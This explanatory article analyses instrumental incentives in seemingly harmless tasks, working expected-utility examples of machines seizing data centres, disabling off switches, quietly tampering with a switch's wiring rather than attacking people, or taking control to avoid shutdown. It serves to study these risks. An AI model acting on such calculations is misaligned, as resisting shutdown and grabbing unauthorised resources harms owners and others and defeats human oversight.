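# Instrumental incentives hidden in harmless-looking tasks, from proving theorems to fetching coffee

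## What it means for a task to contain a hidden incentive

An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something only because it helps with something else. People buy parking tickets, for example, only so that they can park. Artificial intelligence researchers usually use the term when discussing machines with simple, harmless-looking tasks. A machine may do better at its task if it gains computing power, money, time or access beyond what its owner provided (resource acquisition), if it stays switched on, or if it keeps people from interfering, even though its owner asked for none of this. The best-known examples are a machine that has to prove a theorem and would benefit from more computers, and a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if someone switches it off.

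A hidden incentive is a property of the task, and simple arithmetic can often show whether one exists. Whether a particular machine will act on it depends on the machine. Discussions of the subject often confuse these two questions and are often vague about whose goal is at issue.

### Wish, objective and learned behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a briefing for policymakers, describes a person who wants a robot to move a mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. What the person wants includes things too obvious to mention, but a learning algorithm needs an explicit objective, so an engineer writes one. In this example, the objective is a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalises it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The formula omits part of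 what the person wants, because it has no term for cracking the mug. Here, "objective" means whatever determines the score of the machine's choices, whether or not it matches what the person had in mind.

The goal a trained system pursues can differ from both the objective and the wish. Sometimes it matches the objective but not the wish. Rudner and Toner recall a boat in a racing video game that learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because looping earned more points than finishing the race. In other cases the system misses the objective as well. Suppose that during the mug robot's training the right table always stood by the window. A robot that learned "take mugs to the window" would score full marks, and so would one that learned "take mugs to the table", so the engineer could not tell from the scores alone which one she had. The difference would show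 only when somebody moved the table and the window robot competently carried the mug to the wrong place. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) distinguishes it from other failures of generalisation by the fact that the system keeps its competence.

The distinction matters because an incentive exists only relative to a goal. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, mention a student who is rewarded for doing well on homework and copies the answers from a classmate. The teacher wanted the student to learn the material, and copying doesn't help with that, but it is an excellent way to meet the objective of correct answers on the page. So to assess a claim that a task gives a machine a reason to grab resources, we need to know whether the claim concerns the wish, the objective or the goal the machine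 learned. From here on, incentives are relative to the objective unless the text names another goal.

### A test for an incentive

Most plans have more than one possible outcome, so comparing them requires a way to handle uncertainty. The usual method is to multiply the score of each possible outcome, which economists call its utility, by its probability and add up the results. The total is the plan's expected utility. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected utility, even if the next best is only slightly lower.

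The test for an incentive compares two such numbers. Take the best expected score among the available plans that include the step in question, and subtract the best expected score among those that leave it out:

incentive for a step = (best expected score with the step) − (best expected score without it)

If the difference is positive, the objective gives an instrumental incentive to take the step. The strength of the incentive is the size of the difference, which is the number of points lost by not taking the step.

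Suppose a student has an exam across town at nine. Arriving on time is worth 100 points, arriving late is worth 0, and nothing else counts. The bus gets her there on time with probability 0.9, so its expected score is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. Her bicycle has an expected score of 80. Her neighbour's car would get her there on time with probability 0.97, for an expected score of 97. The best plan with the car scores 97 and the best plan without it scores 90, so she has an incentive of 7 points to borrow the car.

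The incentive to borrow the car is the difference between its score and the score of the best plan without it. Comparing the car with staying in bed would give 97 points, which exaggerates what the car adds. If a new railway line opens and gets her there with probability 0.98, the incentive becomes 97 − 98 = −1, so she has no reason to borrow the car, even though it is as fast as before. A change in the objective can also remove the incentive. If she subtracts 10 points for the neighbour's inconvenience, driving scores 87 against 90 for the bus, and she again has no reason to borrow the car.

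Suppose now that the neighbour, who has always agreed so far, agrees half the time, and that the student asks the evening before, so she can still take the bus if he refuses. Asking then has an expected score of 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 90 = 93.5, while taking the keys without asking scores 97. An objective that counts only punctuality therefore gives her an incentive of 3.5 points to take the car without permission. Nobody put it there; it arises because the neighbour can refuse and the objective has no penalty for ignoring him. A real student would be ashamed to do it, because her actual goals include more than punctuality. A maximiser with only the punctuality score would take the car, even if the advantage were a tenth of a point.

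The word "available" in the test also matters. The student would gain if she could stop the morning's rain, but no plan of hers includes doing so, and so she has no incentive to stop it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticizes an earlier formal definition for missing this distinction. That definition was based on what an agent would gain if it could manipulate a variable at will, so it counted events that the agent could not feasibly bring about and overstated the incentives that shape its behaviour.

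An agent's incentives come from its goal and its surroundings together, as *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea with diagrams in which arrows run from an agent's decision, through the things it affects, to its score. One example is a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, but the posts also influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on. The system may therefore be able to raise its score by changing those opinions, for instance with polarising posts that make the clicks more predictable. The paper calls this an instrumental control incentive.

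### Tasks that go on for many steps

A trip to an exam is a single choice, but many tasks given to machines are long sequences of choices in which each action changes the situation for the next. The standard model for these tasks is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states the world can be in, the actions possible in each state, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each other state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. The agent has a policy, a rule that picks an action for every state, instead of a plan. A policy's score is the expected sum of its rewards, where each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later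 and 8.1 after two.

The test carries over, with policies in the place of plans. Take an invented parcel-sorting machine with two states, running and jammed. In each hour that it runs, it can simply sort, which earns 10, or it can stop briefly to oil itself and then sort, which earns 9. Without oil it jams at the end of the hour with probability 0.2, with oil with probability 0.1, and a jammed machine earns nothing ever again. If r is the hourly reward, p the chance of a jam and γ the discount factor, the value V of following one of these routines from now on satisfies

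V = r + γ(1 − p)V, and therefore V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.9, sorting without oil is worth 10 / 0.28, or about 35.7, and sorting with oil is worth 9 / 0.19, or about 47.4. The incentive to oil is nearly 12 points, although the reward contains no term for maintenance and every stop for oil lowers that hour's reward. With γ = 0.5, which gives future reward less weight, the values are about 16.7 and 16.4, so the machine does better to skip the oil, although nothing about the parcels has changed.

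One can also relabel "jammed" as "switched off by the operator" and "oil" as "make the switch harder to reach" without changing the formula or the numbers.

### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument that almost any capable machine would have this kind of incentive. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. His example is a robot that plays chess. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, predicts that such a robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its makers design it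 very carefully. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, explains that a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on because it can't play chess when it is off.

When the test is applied, the argument holds only under conditions that are easy to miss. Suppose the robot's objective is the total number of games it wins, it can expect 900 more wins if it keeps running, and its owner is walking towards the plug. Letting him pull it yields 0 more wins. Trying to block him, with a one-in-ten chance of success, yields an expected 90. If the objective covers only the current game, and the owner waits until that game is over, both numbers are 0 and the incentive disappears. An ordinary chess program has no such incentive either, because it chooses only among legal moves, and no legal move can stop someone from unplugging it.

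The argument also assumes that the robot is a maximiser. Omohundro argues that pressure towards rationality will make it one, since an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources for nothing. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. He thinks a self-improving system would remove such faults from itself when this takes few resources. Nick Bostrom is less sure. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that an agent that does not expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies may lose little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them. This looks right, so the maximiser is best treated as an idealisation that fits some systems better than others.

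Bostrom's paper is the source of the phrase "instrumental convergence". Its thesis is that some instrumental values would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The final goals may be as odd as counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom lists five such values: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources. He hedges most of them. The case for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Agents without easy ways to gather resources may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. This last qualification marks a difference between the thesis and the test above, because resources can be useful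 to whoever has them, as they are for nearly any goal, without being worth the effort of acquiring them. How wide the range of goals is remains disputed.

### From incentive to behaviour

Bostrom objects to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would interfere with most other things they care about, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file. Likewise, the number in the test only compares plans, so a positive result does not imply that the machine values its own survival or anything else.

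A machine may not act on an incentive that its task contains. The student may never think of the neighbour's car, and a machine may likewise fail to find the plan that scores best. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons, other things being equal, but he claims only that an agent that recognises them would pursue the instrumental value in some way, perhaps one that no human had thought of. Training can also make a difference. If developers have penalised a system often enough for touching its off switch, it may leave the switch alone even in a task where touching it would raise its score. And a system that learned a goal other than the objective, like the window robot, has the incentives that go with the goal it learned. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, a review of recent experiments on AI agents, accordingly reads the argument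 as a conditional: a capable system with a goal may have a reason to stay active if staying active helps with the goal, but it does not follow that every AI system will protect itself.

Behaviour that looks instrumental also does not prove that the task contains an incentive for it. Fourie allows that such behaviour can arise from chance combinations of training, user inputs, infrastructure and setting, even when the system's assigned end does not require it. A machine may carry on working after an order to stop because it has learned that stopping would lower its score, because it misread the order, or because it is repeating a habit from training, where finishing the job was always right. The act looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the task so that carrying on no longer improves the score, and see whether the machine still does it.

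## Proving the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes complex numbers as inputs, and the inputs at which it equals zero determine how the prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros lie on one vertical line, except those at the negative even numbers.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis harms nobody, and mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. Until a mathematician and an AI system proved it in November 2026, the problem was also hard enough that a machine could have used almost any amount of computing power on it. That made it a standard example of a harmless task that gives a machine a hidden reason to acquire resources.

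### Where the example comes from

Writers usually attribute the Riemann hypothesis example to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook for his speculation that a machine trying to prove the hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently. This account is secondhand, and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the idea only as one that "possibly originates" with Minsky.

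Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length study of how to build a benevolent AI, describes the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe, in which an AI asked to solve the problem turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gives a shorter version with an unnamed problem. A superintelligence told "to solve a mathematical problem" turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* does name the Riemann hypothesis, and Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* refers to that version.

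Yudkowsky offers two diagnoses of this failure, and only one involves an incentive. In the other, the AI's overall goal is to serve people, and it works on the hypothesis because somebody requested a proof. Converting the solar system is then a mistake by the AI's own standards, since it destroys the people the AI was meant to serve, including the one who asked. Yudkowsky compares it to putting your shoes on before your socks. The AI could make this mistake if it didn't look far enough ahead, either because it spent too little computation on the consequences or because it knew too little to foresee them. He suggests having the AI check how many grams of matter a plan would affect, which takes little computation, and think for longer when the number is large. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as AIs become more intelligent, and to appear in the laboratory in many harmless forms first.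 By the test for an incentive, the AI has no incentive to convert the solar system, because the best plan that includes the conversion scores far below the best plan without it.

The other diagnosis is that somebody has made the proof the AI's highest goal, perhaps its only one. The person asking wanted the proof as a means to something else, and did not want it badly enough to kill six billion people, the world's population at the time. That context is lost when the request becomes the goal. Bostrom briefly gives the same diagnosis, that we mistakenly promote a subgoal to a supergoal. Converting matter into computers is not a mistake on the AI's part, because its objective includes nothing that the conversion damages.

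Yudkowsky thinks it would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" to build such an AI, although he says subtler forms of the idea were common among people who wanted to control AIs by giving them orders. That judgment seems too quick, because people who build or test AI systems often score them on a single measurable result, as the mathematics benchmarks below do, and leave out why anyone wanted that result.

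### What the extra data centres are worth

A machine whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis could have reason to take more computers even when they add little to its chance of success. Suppose it has a 60% chance of finding a proof with one data centre, 75% with ten, and 80% with all the data centres there are, say a thousand. If a proof is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, its expected score equals its chance of finding a proof, so a maximiser takes all thousand. Going from ten to a thousand adds only 0.05 to the score, but nothing in the objective offsets that gain.

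Now let the objective subtract a price c for every extra data centre, as a fraction of the value of a proof. A plan that uses n data centres and finds a proof with probability p(n) has the score

p(n) − c(n − 1).

The machine does better with ten data centres than with one if 0.75 − 9c is greater than 0.60, so c must be below 0.15 / 9, or about 0.017. If c is higher than that, the machine does best with the one data centre it already has. A thousand data centres are better than ten only if 990c is less than 0.05, so c must be below about 0.00005.

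| Price per extra data centre | Score with one | Score with ten | Score with all 1,000 | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.800 | all |
| 0.00001 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.790 | all |
| 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.741 | −0.199 | ten |
| 0.02 | 0.600 | 0.570 | −19.180 | one |

If a proof were worth exactly the million-dollar prize offered for it, the machine would stop at ten data centres if each cost more than about $50, and at one if each cost more than about $16,700. Real data centres cost far more. Even a crude allowance for cost in the objective would therefore rule out the catastrophe, so the example depends on the objective having none. Yudkowsky likewise writes that the gain from converting the whole solar system may be "extremely minor", but that it is still reason enough to do so if no part of the goal depends on how things are now arranged.

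The price also has to cover computing that the machine's owner isn't billed for. If the objective subtracts only the owner's bills, a data centre that the machine breaks into costs nothing, and the top row of the table applies to stolen computers. The machine would then be careful with its owner's money but not with anyone else's.

The risk of failure also reduces the incentive to seize data centres. Suppose the machine tries to seize all thousand, fails with probability q, and is switched off with no proof if it fails. The attempt then scores 0.80 × (1 − q), which is higher than the 0.60 for staying put only if q is below 0.25. Whether a machine has an incentive to try therefore depends on its chance of success as well as its objective.

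This argument assumes that the machine is limited by computing power. The mathematician Terence Tao said in a March interview, quoted by Understanding AI, that people prize the problem partly because solving it seemed to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If searching harder would not have produced that idea, p(n) would have been about the same for one data centre as for a thousand, and the incentive to acquire more would have been close to zero.

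### A model of regions and resources

Using data centres to prove a theorem is one example of a resource serving a goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to show that the argument holds for nearly any goal. Their model is a universe divided into separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, from options that depend on the resources it assigns there. An action may use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent halts, each region contributes points according to its final state, and the agent's score is the total. The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest score.

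The agent is indifferent to a region if all of the region's possible states are worth the same number of points. It may still act there to take resources from it to use elsewhere. The paper calls a way of getting resources a "cheap lunch" if the agent gets back any resources it put in and ends up with more, as when solar panels produce more energy than it took to make them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to a region containing a cheap lunch. They prove that if the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. They also prove that even if the proceeds are useless, at least one optimal strategy extracts resources there, as long as the cheap lunch doesn't tie up anything the agent needs for its other work.

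A little concern for a region doesn't do much to protect it either. Suppose an agent in a laboratory can score 60 points unaided, or 80 if it takes the power and computers of a nearby town. If it is indifferent to the town, it strips the town for the extra 20 points. If it cares about the town, but the town's best and worst possible states differ by only 15 points in its score, it still strips the town, because it gains 20 points and loses at most 15. If the difference were 25 points, the theorem would no longer guarantee that it strips the town, and the agent might leave the town alone.

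In their toy example, the Bit Universe, each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a cell from 0 to 1 or back. It gets points for 1s. Suppose people live in a region that reads 0110 and like it that way, and another region reads 0000. If only the 1s in the other region count, the agent burns all four of the people's cells and uses the energy to turn 0000 into 1111. If 1s count equally everywhere, the agent burns three of the six 0s and flips the other three. This leaves no 0s in the people's region, so they lose their pattern even though the agent cares about their region, because it wants 1s there and they want 0110.

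Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several earlier critics. One claimed that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. They reply that a maximiser would take resources from the Earth as well, unless doing so used up more than it yielded, which they think implausible when each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Others argued that intelligent machines would trade and cooperate. In the model, the agent does so as long as trade brings in more than force would. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it is reasonable to expect this only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

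The theorems are not mathematically difficult, as the two authors say, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The agent knows what every strategy would lead to, so nothing goes wrong by chance, and extra resources never hinder it. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes its own destruction awkward to represent. The authors concede that the results may have little bearing on which strategies a real algorithm, with limited time and knowledge, would find.

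The cheap lunch is the assumption I would question first if the model were applied to data centres.

Seizing resources is a cheap lunch only if it causes no lasting loss, which corresponds to a price of zero and a q of zero in the calculation above. This condition fails if the machine has to fight off its owner or pay a bill that its objective counts. The model therefore extends the top row of the table to a great many goals, but does not establish how often a real machine would be in the situation that row describes.

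### Prove it, decide it, or search for an hour

Small changes in the wording of the task change these numbers considerably. The task "Prove the hypothesis" rewards only a proof. If the hypothesis is false, no amount of computing power will produce one, but a maximiser that still assigns some probability to finding a proof will keep collecting computers.

If the objective is to decide rigorously whether the hypothesis is true, a disproof counts as well as a proof. Newsbricks' *Anthropic Claude Solved the 167-Year-Old Riemann Hypothesis* points out that a single zero off the critical line would be enough to disprove it. The search for such a zero can be divided among any number of computers. Checking more zeros can never prove the hypothesis, but the search gives a machine that hasn't yet found the answer another use for extra computers, so its incentive to take them may well be larger.

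The incentive to take over computers shrinks if the objective requires only a correct yes or no. Mathematicians have assumed for decades that the hypothesis is true. A machine that is 95% sure can answer "yes" at once and expect a score of 0.95. Taking all the world's computers could add at most 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the proof task, so a penalty a quarter as large is enough to deter it. A maximiser would still take them if there were no penalty.

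How safe it is to tell the machine to "search for one hour" depends on how it is scored. If it scores points for finding a proof within the hour, it has no use for any time after that, but it has a stronger reason to acquire many computers at once, because it can't make up for a shortage by searching for longer. If it scores points for searching for an hour, whatever the result, one data centre is enough, and it has no incentive to acquire more except to resolve any doubt about whether the hour is really over. But it also has no reason to search well, and could get full marks by spending the hour checking the same zero again and again.

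### Budgets and conduct in current AI mathematics

People who use AI systems to work on open problems today usually limit the money or time involved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems from the many hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, only an offline collection of papers and tools such as a computer algebra system. An attempt succeeds if the model produces a proof or a disproof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checking program is designed to resist cheating.

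This scoring rule resembles the bare goal in the thought experiment. A proof that costs $299 scores the same as one that costs $30, so the model loses nothing by buying more computing power until the money runs out. A spending cap is easier to set than a price on computing power, since nobody has to work out what a proof is worth. But the cap only limits which plans the model can carry out and doesn't change its objective. If a model found a way around the cap, the scoring rule would give it a reason to use it.

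Epoch AI's results give a rough idea of how strong that reason would be. In the benchmark run, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying set-ups, and it solved three more. Each solution to those three cost at least $363, so going over the $300 cap did produce proofs. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, against roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, or about eleven times as much money for five solved problems instead of two. Most of the other problems got between two and five attempts each, 172 in total, and none of these succeeded. The returns diminish much as they do in the invented figures of 60, 75 and 80%, but Epoch AI varied the number of attempts and the set-up as well as the budget, so one can't attribute the extra proofs to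 money alone. By 29 October, Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by somebody, with or without AI.

The fullest account a developer has given of what AI systems do during such work concerns the Riemann hypothesis itself. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased research version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are other instances of Claude. They ran 2,400 shell commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts and checked one another's arguments. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or word fragments, of output.

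Claude improved a result related to the Riemann hypothesis but did not prove the hypothesis itself, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* emphasized. Mathematicians had previously shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work.

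A system maximising the chance of a proof would have behaved differently. It would not have needed encouragement, whereas Anthropic says that Claude was sceptical about its prospects at the start and that Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going". It would also have had no reason to stop and write up a side result that Anthropic doesn't expect to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. And none of the steps Anthropic describes involved taking computers that the company had not provided. This is some evidence that Claude was pursuing a broader goal than the literal request, something closer to being useful to the person who made it. The evidence is limited because it comes from the model's own developer, in an announcement about mathematics. It is also a little unclear how much Sumner steered Claude. The authorship note in Claude (2026) credits Sumner with having "guided the investigation",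 which sounds like more than encouragement.

Three months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. They had worked on it together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof consists of some 17 million lines of Lean. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement. Much less is known about the computers used. Grey Enlightenment's blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used, and Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times'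 *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Epoch AI had already made the same complaint about AI companies' mathematical results in general.

A machine has now helped prove the Riemann hypothesis without destroying the solar system. That doesn't refute the argument, which was about a maximiser with no other goal and the power to take what it wanted. Yudkowsky sees the proof as a bad sign. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as calling the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". His worry is about capability. In the calculation above, a more capable machine is less likely to fail if it tries to seize other people's computers, but it also has less to gain from trying, because it is more likely to find the proof on the computers it has. If one data centre already gave it a 99% chance, seizing the rest could add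 at most 0.01 to its score, and the attempt would be worth making only if it failed less than one time in a hundred.

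## Fetching the coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has for years used the example of a robot that fetches coffee to argue that almost any task gives a machine a reason to protect itself. The robot has little use for a thousand data centres, but it has to keep running to deliver the coffee.

### Russell's argument

In Russell's June 2016 version, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a robot's sole directive is to fetch coffee. He writes that the robot will have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. This incentive arises without anyone building in a wish to survive, because a dead machine can't achieve its purpose. His slides for a January 2017 workshop, *Stuart Russell Workshop* (2017), shorten the argument to "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He used the line again three months later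 in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and told the audience to repeat it to themselves three times a day. A later set of slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the robot should Taser the other customers at Starbucks.

The slogan leaves out several premises. In full, the argument needs these:

1. The robot's objective is to deliver the coffee, and nothing else counts.
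2. If somebody switches the robot off before it delivers, there will be no coffee.
3. Somebody might do so.
4. The robot can do something that makes this less likely.
5. Doing it costs the robot less, in expected coffee, than it gains.
6. The robot knows all this and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

It follows that the robot disables its off-switch. Russell's short versions don't state the fifth premise, and his book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls disabling the off-switch a "necessary subgoal" of fetching the coffee. That is too strong, because most errands would succeed with the switch intact. Disabling it is at most useful, and whether it is useful depends on the downsides.

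*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a version that doesn't need the fifth premise. In this version, the agent itself chooses at every step between "off", which brings no reward from then on, and its other actions. An optimal agent never chooses "off" while carrying on is worth more than zero. But the agent gives up nothing by declining to switch itself off, whereas it would need at least a little time to stop somebody else from doing so.

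The passage in *Human Compatible* extends the argument to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, and concludes that AI systems will act to preserve themselves given "more or less *any* definite objective". Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that the words "more or less" matter. He proposes giving an AI the primary goal of getting itself shut down, with useful work as its second-best option. The first premise then fails, because delivering the coffee is no longer the machine's only goal, or even its main one. Conitzer warns that such a machine might still make major changes in the world to ensure its shutdown.

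### A model with numbers

Russell gave the argument a mathematical form in 2019, in a Facebook discussion that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, had shared an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself produce a drive to dominate. Russell replied that it is "trivial to construct a toy MDP" in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee, a human has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. He said the optimal agent will necessarily press the button.

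He gave no formula, but it is easy to supply one. Suppose the robot is n steps from the person who wants the coffee. The state of the MDP is the number of steps left and whether the danger of shutdown still exists, plus two end states, "delivered" and "off". Delivery pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. If the robot simply walks, somebody switches it off on the way with probability p. It can first spend d extra steps on removing the danger, which always works. For the calculation it doesn't matter whether the robot disables its own switch or the human. With γ as the discount factor, the two plans have these values:

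walk straight there: (1 − p)γ^n

disable the switch, then walk: γ^(n + d)

Dividing both by γ^n shows that disabling the switch pays only if

γ^d > 1 − p.

With γ = 0.99 and d = 1, the two sides are equal when p is 1%. If p is lower, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because one step of delay reduces the expected value more than the danger does. If p is 10% and the errand takes 20 steps, walking is worth about 0.736 and disabling the switch first is worth about 0.810, so the incentive to disable it is about 0.074 of the value of a coffee.

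The table gives the chance of shutdown above which disabling the switch is worthwhile.

| Discount factor | Disabling takes 1 step | 10 steps | 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 45.3% |
| 0.9 | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.8% |

Russell's "however small" holds in the top row, and also when disabling the switch takes no time, since d is then 0. If the robot cares about delay and disabling the switch takes time, some chances of shutdown will always be too small to justify the delay. Russell's claim is, as he called it, "a simple mathematical observation", but it needs a condition he didn't state.

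Suppose an office robot is fetching coffee that loses half its value in ten minutes, and the robot needs 30 seconds to reach its off switch and disable it. That delay lowers the coffee's value by about 3.4%, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch only if the chance of being shut down during the errand is higher than that. If people hardly ever switch the robot off mid-errand, it has no reason to touch the switch.

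The length of the errand cancels out of the formula, but a longer errand raises p, the total chance of shutdown. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1% at each step, a robot with γ = 0.99 that can disable its switch in one step should leave the switch alone on an errand of 10 steps and disable it on an errand of 11.

### Attempts that might fail

Zador objected that Russell's button works too well. Real people might retaliate against a robot that attacked them, or build armed robots to protect themselves, so killing a human puts the coffee at considerable risk. To express this in the model, let r be the chance that the attempt itself ends the errand. Disabling the switch is then worth (1 − r)γ^(n + d), and it pays only if

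(1 − r)γ^d > 1 − p.

Without discounting, this reduces to r < p, meaning the attempt must put the errand at less risk than the possible shutdown does. With γ = 0.99, d = 1 and p = 10%, the robot should try only if r is below about 9%. People seldom switch off a robot that is bringing them coffee, but they would almost certainly react if it attacked somebody. So Zador is right that violence would usually be a poor way to deliver the coffee.

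His objection is weaker against quiet methods. Suppose p is 10% and there is no discounting, so walking scores 0.90. Attacking the owner ends the errand half the time and scores 0.50. Loosening a wire behind the switch ends it one time in a hundred and scores 0.99. The robot has no incentive to attack, but it has an incentive of 0.09 to loosen the wire. Zador himself suggested a peaceful method, an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch, to show that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

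Russell and Zador were partly arguing about different claims. Russell insisted that he had described the optimal solution of one particular MDP, and that changing the MDP doesn't refute him any more than changing a 2 to a 3 refutes 2 + 2 = 4. Zador compared the killer robot to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, a correct solution but not a natural one. Russell's MDP shows, as he intended, that the incentive can arise without emotions or a built-in survival instinct, but it doesn't show how often a real robot would face such favourable odds.

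A machine has much more to gain from avoiding shutdown if its job never ends. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a reward at every step for as long as it runs. At each step, there is a fixed chance that humans will shut it down, unless it accepts a one-off penalty to take control permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a reward of 1 per step, cooperating for ever is worth about 50 points. Taking control is worth 99 points minus the penalty, so it is the better choice if the penalty is below about 49 points.

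Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the agent with nothing, and trying had no other downside, the agent should still try if its chance of failure was below about 49%. A coffee robot with a 20-step errand, the same discount factor and the same 1% risk at each step should try to disable its switch only if its chance of failure is below about 17%, even if disabling it takes just one step. The robot's threshold is lower because it would lose only one coffee if it were shut down, whereas Saklakov's agent would lose all its future rewards.

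### Would anybody build such a robot?

LeCun's opening point in the 2019 debate was that the robot's "self-preservation instinct" disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that you can then turn it off. He did not dispute Russell's algebra. His point is correct in the model, because the robot has nothing left to protect after delivery. But the robot may already have disabled the switch by then, and its objective gives it no reason to repair the switch.

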